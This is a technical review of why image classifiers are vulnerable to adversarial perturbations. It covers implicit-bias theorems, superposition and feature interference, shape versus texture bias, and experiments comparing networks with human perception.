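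1. The starting weights are tiny, so the first training step largely determines which units are active. After it, every positive unit is active on every positive training point, and every negative unit on every negative one.
2. Each training point pulls the active units of its own class towards itself. The pull is stronger if the network fits that point less well.
3. The network fits all the points about equally well throughout training, so all the clusters in a class pull with nearly equal force.
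4. The noise in individual points has little effect on the total, and each unit's weights approach a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres.

In symbols, the weights w of every unit that votes for class s satisfy

‖w − λ Σ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖²‖ ≤ o(d^(−1/2)),

where the sum runs over the clusters of class s and λ is the same for all units. No unit specialises. The network classifies almost every ordinary input correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at a budget of order √(d/k). This settles, for a slightly simpler network, a conjecture by Min and Vidal that training converges to such an average.

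The proof requires d to be at least of order k^10, which for ten clusters means billions of dimensions. In simulations with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training points, the units still averaged their clusters. They also did so with 50,000 points and when the centres were not exactly orthogonal or equally long. Averaging did depend on a small learning rate and small starting weights, so gradient descent does not always produce it.

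### How finer labels restore robustness

*Feature Averaging* proves that if each training point is labelled with its cluster and the network learns to tell all k clusters apart, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a binary classifier. This classifier is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

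With the finer labels, it no longer helps for one cluster's unit to respond to other clusters in the same class, because those inputs have a different label. But a network can fit the finer labels without being robust. The paper constructs another network that also identifies every cluster correctly, in which each unit responds to its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Perturbations of order √(d/k) are enough to fool this network. Gradient descent could have converged to it, but does not.

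The same algorithm thus favours a fragile function when there are two labels and a robust one when there are k. Its implicit bias is better described as a tendency to merge whatever the labels allow, not as a general preference for fragile functions.

An experiment with real images supports the same conclusion. The researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the original ten classes. When they used both networks to choose between the groups, the one trained on ten classes was more robust. The same was true for handwritten digits. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also trained on ten classes, and they still fail almost completely at the usual perturbation budgets. If averaging is the cause, it must also happen within classes, among features such as an animal's parts. The paper cites work that fits this idea,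 in which labelling the parts of objects made classifiers more robust.

Adversarial training on the artificial clusters also pushed units to specialise, but less completely than finer labels did. The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and slightly less robust than those trained on cluster names.

### Changing the activation function or the optimiser

If implicit bias causes the fragility, a different bias should be able to remove it with the data unchanged. The orthogonal points in the earlier table show how the activation function could do this. When a ReLU unit without a threshold is active, its output is ‖w‖‖x‖ cos α, where α is the angle between the weights and the input. Consider a unit whose output is instead

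‖w‖‖x‖ (cos α)^p

when the cosine is positive. A unit that serves K orthogonal points has a cosine of only 1/√K with each of them. Compared with K separate units, its cost in squared weights is K^(p/2) to K. Sharing is cheaper if p is below 2, and separate units are cheaper if p is above 2. With 500 points per class, a shared unit costs about 22 times less than separate ones when p is 1, as in a ReLU network, and about 22 times more when p is 3.

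Separate units of the second kind are also robust without thresholds. Slightly activating hundreds of opposing units has little effect, because the cube of a small cosine is close to zero. This calculation compares only weight sizes and does not prove where gradient descent would end, but it gives a reason for the link between activation function and robustness that *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* describes in trained two-layer networks.

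The optimiser can also make linear models more robust, as the L1 prior did in the earlier example of two classifiers. But both this robustness and the guarantee for linear convolutional networks in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* depend on matching the bias to a known attack, and neither result covers deep non-linear networks.

### How far the theorems reach

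The prior account assumes that a robust function fits the training data as well as the fragile one. Experiments with photographs have not confirmed this, but Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues construct such a function in their settings and prove that gradient flow converges to a fragile one instead. These theorems are the strongest support for the prior account because they isolate implicit bias more cleanly than any experiment in this debate.

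The theorems for trained networks cover only one hidden layer, and their assumptions fit photographs poorly. They require data in nearly orthogonal groups, but photographs of different objects share lighting, backgrounds and textures. The theorem for clusters also requires a very large number of dimensions. With noise of standard deviation 1, its assumption fails for any number of clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and ten exactly orthogonal clusters would satisfy it only above about 50 million dimensions. The simulations suggest that the effect appears in far fewer dimensions than the proofs require, but they use the same kind of artificial data.

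Another difficulty is that the predicted effect is small compared with the fragility of real networks. With k = 10 orthogonal clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length √(d/k), or about 17.5, changes an averaging network's answer. The most robust classifier has a corresponding length of 39.2, which is only a little over twice as long. The smaller perturbation is still about a third as long as a cluster centre, whereas attacks on real CIFAR-10 networks succeed with changes of less than 2% of the image's length. Averaging alone would produce that much fragility only if the network merged about 3,000 nearly orthogonal features, almost as many as the image has values. Fragility left over from the starting weights could explain some of the difference, since random networks are already vulnerable at about that scale. But the theorems for trained networks describe the limit of very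 long training or assume tiny starting weights, so they leave out most of what a real network may retain from its starting weights.

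## Superposition as an explanation

In the theorems on trained networks, fragility comes from hidden units that serve many clusters, even though the network has enough units to give each cluster its own. A layer may also share units because it has too few. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent, suspect that superposition causes much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples.

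This work uses "feature" slightly differently, to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations (the outputs of its units). Such a feature need not predict the label.

### How a layer stores extra features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

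h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i, and b contains one constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. With weights of 1 and −1, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reconstructs the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It reconstructs inputs such as (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6) exactly. It fails only when both features are active, as when it reconstructs (0.8, 0.6) as (0.2, 0). If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in one input in 400.

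The ReLU is essential. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. When features were dense, the networks of Elhage and colleagues stored only as many features as they had dimensions. As sparsity rose, the networks stored more, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and later in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

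### How small interferences add up

To read feature i, the network projects h onto wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. It would vanish if the directions were orthogonal, but no more than m directions can be orthogonal in m dimensions.

If 100 features are represented by unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all pairs including each vector with itself, must total at least 100²/20 = 500, or 5 per feature. Each feature's overlap with itself contributes 1. The remaining 4 are spread over the other 99 features, so a typical overlap is about 0.2 even in the best arrangement.

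On an ordinary input with five active features, the interference mostly cancels, typically leaving about 0.26. A negative constant in b can filter out much of this. An attacker can change each of the 99 other features by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the readout. If every overlap has size 0.2, each change adds 0.01 to the readout, and together they add 0.99, about as much as switching feature i fully on.

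The best L2 attack spreads its budget in proportion to the overlaps and shifts the readout by

ε √(1 + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²),

which is about 2.2ε here and would be ε without superposition. The square of that factor is 5, the number of features per dimension. This fits with what Elhage and colleagues measured when they attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

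They added that the vulnerability may remain even with infinite training data, because superposition is still the best way to reconstruct sparse inputs. If so, the error account cannot explain the vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but they had to make the attacks 80% as long as the input to eliminate it. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice.

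### Changing sparsity and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. Their toy model has 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were, training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs. They then attacked each network with one gradient step, again a tenth as long as the average input.

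Sparser data produced more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error under attack rather than a wrong label, because the toy model has no classes.

Sparsity is a property of the data, so this experiment changes the inputs as well as the representation. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, hide the effect, since fewer active features leave an attack fewer ReLU units to act through. Their second experiment holds sparsity fixed and compares ordinary with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

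Even in the toy model, the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition, measured in features per dimension, would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that this is because some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, by the error of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. They expected larger errors when the layer has more superposition, because the autoencoder then has more features to model and more overlap between them to separate.

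The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that another team had trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When limited to the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders for more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Adversarial images also activated more of the learned directions than ordinary images. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 directions, compared with 128 under the one-step attack and 351 under projected gradient descent.

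Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in ResNet18, so they changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. The experiment therefore cannot show that superposition makes a real network fragile. They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the autoencoder's error, but a plausible one is that a robust network may ignore much of the fine detail in an image. Activations that carry less information are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The larger number of active directions is also weak evidence, since an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more directions to describe any unusual one.

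A different measure gives a less favourable result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features share the layer's activity. If pᵢ is the share of total activation that goes to feature i, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Forty features with equal shares give F = 40, or two effective features per neuron in a layer of 20 neurons. If superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this ratio. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised the ratio while making the network more robust. The ratio rose on simple tasks in networks with capacity to spare and fell on hard tasks or in small networks. This pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18, on images of handwritten digits and clothes and on CIFAR-10.

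The two findings are compatible if ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet18. But F measures how evenly a network spreads its activity over features, not how much the features' directions overlap, so a network could gain effective features and still reduce the interference that an attacker needs. The results of Bereska and colleagues show that more features per neuron do not always mean more vulnerability, but they leave open whether interference causes vulnerability.

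### Four classes in two dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied superposition in classifiers using an artificial task. The input lists the evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must compress the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, before it computes the class scores. Unlike with photographs, the experimenter can calculate the correct label after any perturbation.

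For an L2 budget, the perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₜ − wₛ),

where Wₑ maps the input into the m dimensions and each w is the direction along which the network reads a class. In the trained networks, each class's evidence entered along nearly the same direction as the one used to read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c · (wₜ − wₛ), including classes that have nothing to do with s or t.

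Suppose a network stores four classes in two dimensions, with A pointing right, C left, B up and D down. Its score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. To turn an A into a B, the formula lowers the evidence for A and D and raises the evidence for B and C, all by the same amount.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
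|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.56 |

After the attack, A still has the most evidence, but the network outputs B. With four dimensions and orthogonal directions, the scores would equal the evidence, and the network would still output A.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed the correct label. With three times as many classes as dimensions, the perturbations from successful projected gradient descent attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction the formula predicts.

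That match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, and gradient descent should find that attack with or without superposition. An independent replication in 2026 found the same match when every class had its own direction, although those attacks could not change the network's answer. The evidence that superposition is a cause is that attacks succeed when the directions overlap and fail when they do not.

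### Correlated data and transfer

The arrangement of the directions depends on which features tend to occur together. Interference does the most harm between features that are active at the same time, so training tends to reduce it between features that often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features end up orthogonal if there is room. If there isn't, they end up close together, and in extreme cases the network merges them. Features that never occur together can share a dimension with little harm, often as an opposite pair.

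Stevinson and colleagues used this to explain transfer. They trained networks from different random starting weights on data with three kinds of correlation, then tried each network's adversarial examples on the others.

| Correlation between classes in the inputs | Arrangement across networks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
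| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together | Nearly identical | 98% |

Two networks share adversarial examples when they agree on which features overlap and by how much. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every overlap, and therefore the best attack, unchanged. On this explanation, attacks transfer because the correlations in the data determine how networks pack their features, so different networks pack them in the same way. The data account instead attributes transfer to the networks all finding the same fragile pattern in the inputs.

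### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's score with how much that class's direction overlapped with the direction from the source class to the target. They left out the source and target classes because the values for those two follow from the aim of the attack.

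The correlation between the lists fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar overlaps, in which visually similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were close together.

Geometry alone would produce part of this trend. A random step that favours the target over the source has an average cosine similarity with the predicted direction of about 0.64 in two dimensions and about 0.26 in ten. Lists based on such steps would also agree less as the layer widened. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy on ordinary images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

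The low correlation in the wider layer matters because standard networks also have wide layers. A standard CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, so the class directions need not overlap, yet it fails almost completely under the usual attacks. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main source of its fragility, though features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most where capacity is limited.

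### Features built to be fragile

Adam Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) links superposition back to the data account. Elimadi used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features robust and the other 70 non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features and leaves fewer to store.

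The set-up may guarantee this result. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, and set the attack's length to a tenth of the average input's. When each feature is active 10% of the time, a typical input has three active robust features with values near 5.7, which allows an attack of about 0.9. The seven or so active non-robust features have values near 0.19 and a combined length of only 0.5. The attack can therefore erase all of them at once, but can change a robust feature by only about a sixth. The non-robust features also contribute little to the training loss, since squared error gives a feature with a thirtieth of the amplitude 900 times less weight.

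Elimadi's first experiment, in which all the features had the same amplitude, is more informative. Adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the rest. No feature in that data was more fragile than another, so adversarial training can reduce superposition even when there are no non-robust features to discard. However, Elimadi chose the sparsity range because the effect appears consistently there.

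### Casper's objections

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised Elhage and colleagues' original evidence in 2023. His first objection was that it showed only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may become easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, even if those features do not overlap.

Later experiments partly address this. Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training to change the amount of superposition without changing the data, although such training may alter a network in other ways. The replication of Stevinson and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. A network with two dimensions for eight classes kept 18.7% accuracy under attack, while one with five dimensions for ten classes kept 70.5%. The second network was more robust despite having more classes, so the number of features alone can't explain the difference.

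Casper also questioned how features per dimension are measured, which is by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions. In many networks, multiplying the weights by a constant would raise this measure without changing any predicted label. A commenter replied that the toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also used a second measure that rescaling does not affect, and its results broadly agreed with those of the first. Casper welcomed the clarification. The commenter accepted that the first measure does not carry over to other models, and the objection still applies to real networks.

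Another worry was the starting weights, whose usual scale depends on a layer's width. Casper could not find how Elhage and colleagues had set them. Width-dependent scaling cannot explain the trend that Gorton and Lewis found, because all their networks had the same width.

Casper gave most weight to a prediction about the shape of networks. If narrow layers force more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of similar size and performance. He cited 2022 work by Huang and colleagues that found the opposite. Xander Davies replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Casper answered that a narrow layer must still hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both hold the same total.

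Casper's answer is correct but incomplete, because a deep network need not hold every feature in every layer. It can compute a few features at a time and discard those that later layers don't use. Settling the question would require measuring how many features each layer holds in networks of both shapes. Huang and colleagues' result is evidence against a simple link between width and fragility, but it does not test interference directly.

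### Between the data and the prior

Superposition in the toy models requires features to be sparse and to outnumber the dimensions. Sparsity is a property of the data, while whether features outnumber dimensions depends partly on the architecture. Correlations between features in the data also determine which features overlap.

Even so, the data account describes the result poorly. In the example with four classes, evidence for C helps B only because this network stores C opposite A. It is not a fragile sign of B in the data, and it would not help B in a network with four dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues make the general point that a feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain the mislabelled-image experiment, because perturbations combine features that are useful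 in themselves. The example allows for this, since the attack also raises the true evidence for B. But the changes to C and D would help only a network that packs its classes similarly.

The explanation based on priors fits superposition better, though not in its strict form, which requires a robust function that fits the data just as well. A layer with 20 dimensions and 100 sparse features has no such function. To avoid interference, it would have to drop 80 features and reconstruct its inputs less accurately. Robustness then reduces accuracy, as it does in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. A wider layer could remove this conflict, but no classifier could remove the one in their task. Superposition therefore counts mainly as part of the prior in the broad sense, which includes the architecture.

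The strict form may apply where a network has enough capacity to represent features separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that single neurons can come to respond to several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 dimensions, no narrow layer and an increasing penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions that carried 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, fewer than the number of classes, and the attacks increasingly followed the overlaps between classes. These networks could have kept all ten classes apart, but the penalty led them to share dimensions, much as the preference for small weights leads to shared units in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues.

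## Comparison with human vision and the effect of scale

Christiano and Dai both judged neural networks by comparing them with people. This can mislead, because people and networks learn from different data and are rarely given the same test.

### Shape and texture

The best-known difference is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks lean towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues reported this in 2018. The test uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. These are made by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface texture of another. The shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape ("cat") among all those that match either the shape or the texture ("elephant").

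Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, suggests that convolution mostly picks up texture because far more pixels belong to textures than to the outlines of objects. He observes that small attacks leave the edges in an image almost intact, and recommends building and testing networks on sketches, which have little texture. He expects the same bias toward texture in vision transformers, because their first step is a convolution.

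At least one transformer has largely lost the bias toward texture. A commenter on *Adversarial Examples*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, quoted figures for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, published in 2023. It classified images by shape in 87% of decisions, compared with 96% for people. This was much closer to people than earlier networks, though it still chose texture about three times as often as people did.

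A strong shape bias doesn't guarantee robustness. The conflict test measures which of two clear cues a network follows, not how far an attack's faint change can alter its evidence for either cue. A person can see that the edges are intact, but the network's way of detecting them may still be fragile. Overall brightness still distinguished Nakkiran's black and white squares after every small attack, yet the fully trained network failed.

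### The LessWrong exchange on scale

The 22-billion-parameter transformer came up because Dai had cited networks' emphasis on fine detail as a sign of a non-human bias. A respondent said this was "found to not be true at scale" and seemed specific to convolutional networks. The respondent also guessed that smaller animal brains have similar problems.

A sceptic asked whether scale itself had made networks rely more on shape, as people do. Researchers had been pursuing that goal by changing architectures and training methods while also making the networks larger. Because a benchmark for shape bias existed, the sceptic suspected that this effort explained the result. The respondent answered that people had predicted the trend long before anyone had the resources to test it. That explains why the evidence arrived late, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of data and training.

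The sceptic then asked why matching a human bias should need such an enormous dataset. The respondent said that a network with 20 billion parameters would have about 2,000 parameters for every image in a set of 10 million, and would very likely overfit without heavy regularisation. The respondent then treated human vision as a film at 60 frames a second. Someone who watches for 12 hours a day sees almost 9.5 billion frames in ten years, nearly a thousand times the number of images in that set.

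Those numbers matter for the prior account, according to which networks choose functions people would not choose *from the same data*. That comparison has not been made, because no person has learned to see from only 50,000 still pictures. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the film contains much less variety than its frame count suggests, but unlike a set of separate photographs, it shows the same object under thousands of slight changes. Part of the gap between people and networks could therefore come from what each has seen. If a larger dataset closes the gap, the learner's prior may not have changed, because the extra data may now determine what the prior determined before.

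The two also disagreed about unfamiliar images. The sceptic accepted that larger networks make fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of image, but saw no reason why they should generalise to other kinds as people do. The respondent thought that neither a network nor the human visual system generalises well to truly new conditions, and that people cope by experimenting, reasoning and talking to each other. On this view, it is unfair to compare a classifier with a whole person, who uses much more than vision. But people don't need those extra abilities for ordinary adversarial examples, because they see the right object without having to think about it.

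The respondent conceded that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" in the large transformer and said only that they would look less weird. The exchange was therefore about how networks treat images that nobody has optimised to fool them.

### Agreement on photographs and agreement under attack

Let f(x) be a network's label for an image and h(x) a person's. Their agreement on ordinary images is the share of photographs for which

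f(x) = h(x).

Their agreement under attack is the share for which

f(x + δ) = h(x + δ) for every allowed perturbation δ.

High agreement with human labels on ordinary images does not guarantee any agreement under attack. A standard ResNet-50 that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 76.52% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and none under attack. In the concentric spheres task, networks that made no errors on 20 million test points still misclassified points close to typical ones. A larger training set of ordinary images can thus raise agreement on such images without much improving agreement under attack.

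CLIP, a model trained on a massive dataset to match images with captions, scores how well an image fits a caption. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and followed the gradient until the score reached 0.6, twice what a real photograph gets. This worked equally well for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, and all the results look like noise to a person. This suggests that a very large dataset and a different training objective did not give CLIP anything like a human sense of what counts as a bedroom. But the CLIP model in this test was far smaller than the 22-billion-parameter transformer, so the result doesn't show what happens at the largest scale.

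### Perturbations that change what people see

If a network agreed with people even under attack, any perturbation that changed its answer would also change theirs. *Adversarial Examples* describes an early sign of this in the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues. An attacker had to change the digits considerably before the network's accuracy collapsed, and those changes made sense to a person. The attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the left side of an 8 to make a 3, although some meaningless specks remained.

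Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran the corresponding experiment on people. They used four kinds of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each kind to attack photographs from nine animal classes, with budgets of up to 30. Online participants saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine classes.

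The images have 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values in total. At a budget of 30, the typical change is about 0.077 per value, or about 20 of 255 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs usually lie about 130 apart, so the attack covers less than a quarter of that distance. Random noise of the same length had no effect on people's answers.

| Perturbations at a budget of 30 | Effect on people |
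|---|---|
| Made for the ordinary network | Very little disruption, and no shift towards the target class |
| Made for the network trained at a budget of 3, any wrong answer accepted | About 90% of answers no longer name the original class |
| Made for the network trained at a budget of 3, with a chosen target class | About 60% of answers name the target, against 11% by guessing |
| Blended with a photograph of the target class | No shift towards the target |

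The targeted attacks show that people were not merely confused, because confused people would not name one prescribed class 60% of the time. The 90% figure alone could not show this, since random guessing among nine classes would miss the original 89% of the time. The result also held for other starting images, with success rates of 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. However, the images made from noise often looked unconvincing for some target classes. Participants had to pick one of nine answers, so they could not report a dog with odd markings or a blur that only vaguely suggested a frog.

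Gaziv and colleagues found that varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, but the strength of the adversarial training mattered. Compared with perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, those from the network trained at 1 affected people less, and those from the network trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less.

People were still more robust than the networks. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a second network trained at a budget of 3. That factor may overstate the human advantage, because the attack was guided by a network closely related to the second one. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain to tailor perturbations to people in the same way, but such perturbations might succeed at smaller sizes.

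### Brief glimpses and single neurons

Earlier work with ordinary networks found a weaker effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that perturbations made to fool several image models at once also caused people to make errors when they saw the images only briefly. In one example, the perturbation made a cat look like a dog. Borji questions the result because the perturbations were visible, the effect was small though statistically significant, and the experiment needed further controls to rule out ordinary distortions such as blur. He adds that later studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images.

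Gaziv and colleagues' experiments answer part of this criticism, since the effect is large and persists with much longer viewing. They do not answer the objection about visibility, because a change of 20 brightness steps per value is visible too.

Recordings from animals suggest that small perturbations can affect a biological visual system at an early stage of processing. Gaziv and colleagues summarise recordings from the primate visual system, apparently those Guo and colleagues (2022) made in monkeys. Units in the deep layers of adversarially trained networks were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as neurons in the corresponding brain area. The networks also predicted very small image changes to which those neurons were unexpectedly sensitive.

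Gaziv and colleagues took this as a reason to look for the same weakness in human perception. If the neurons resemble the network's units, small perturbations might change people's answers as they do the network's. But an animal's perception could be robust even if its individual neurons are sensitive, because its decisions depend on many neurons and later processing may average out a large disturbance in one of them.

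### Whether people have adversarial examples

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires a person's judgement of the image to stay the same, so people cannot have adversarial examples. If a perturbation makes people see a frog, it has changed the correct label. By that standard, the adversarially trained network succeeded on the images of Gaziv and colleagues, because its answer changed along with people's.

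The question makes sense only with another standard of correctness. One possible standard is the object that was photographed. By that standard, the participants were wrong about most of the perturbed dogs. Another is what people would say after studying the image for as long as they liked. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for at most 800 milliseconds, so their data do not establish what people would say with unlimited time.

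Borji rejects the comparison between adversarial examples and visual illusions. He argues that illusions take skill to design, while a single gradient step fools a network. He also thinks human vision evolved to trade a little accuracy on rare images for reliability on almost all others, whereas almost every image has a close variant that a network gets wrong. The 2023 experiments weaken the first point, because an algorithm generated their images from arbitrary photographs without human guidance or data on human behaviour. Illusions may have been hard to find partly because nobody had a good enough model of human vision to search with.

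His second point holds up better at small budgets. Perturbations that completely defeat ordinary networks leave people's answers almost unchanged, even when they are far larger than they need to be to defeat the networks. The human standard is therefore clear enough to count against ordinary networks. It is less useful for judging the most robust ones, because people's answers begin to change at perturbations only about twice as large, and a network that never changed its answer at a budget of 30 would also disagree with people.

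### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues compare networks with people across the whole space of images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class probability until the image crosses that threshold. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill.

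Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation, the ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

Ten equal variances give an estimate of 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates. A second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. In a set with d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, which is about 1.035 times for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 times for 500. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

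| Images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | About 250 | About 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | About 20 | — |
| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | Over 130,000 of 150,528 | — |

Networks confidently assign a class to far more images than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

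To connect dimension with fragility, they model a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius. Every dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. In Euclidean length, that is a fall from about 22 to 7, and 7 is still four times the longest perturbation that the usual L-infinity budget allows. The toy model therefore gives the right trend but not the full fragility of real networks.

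Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, and random images lay further from those classes. The correlation also held on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few classes had samples that people could recognise. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only noise, with ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

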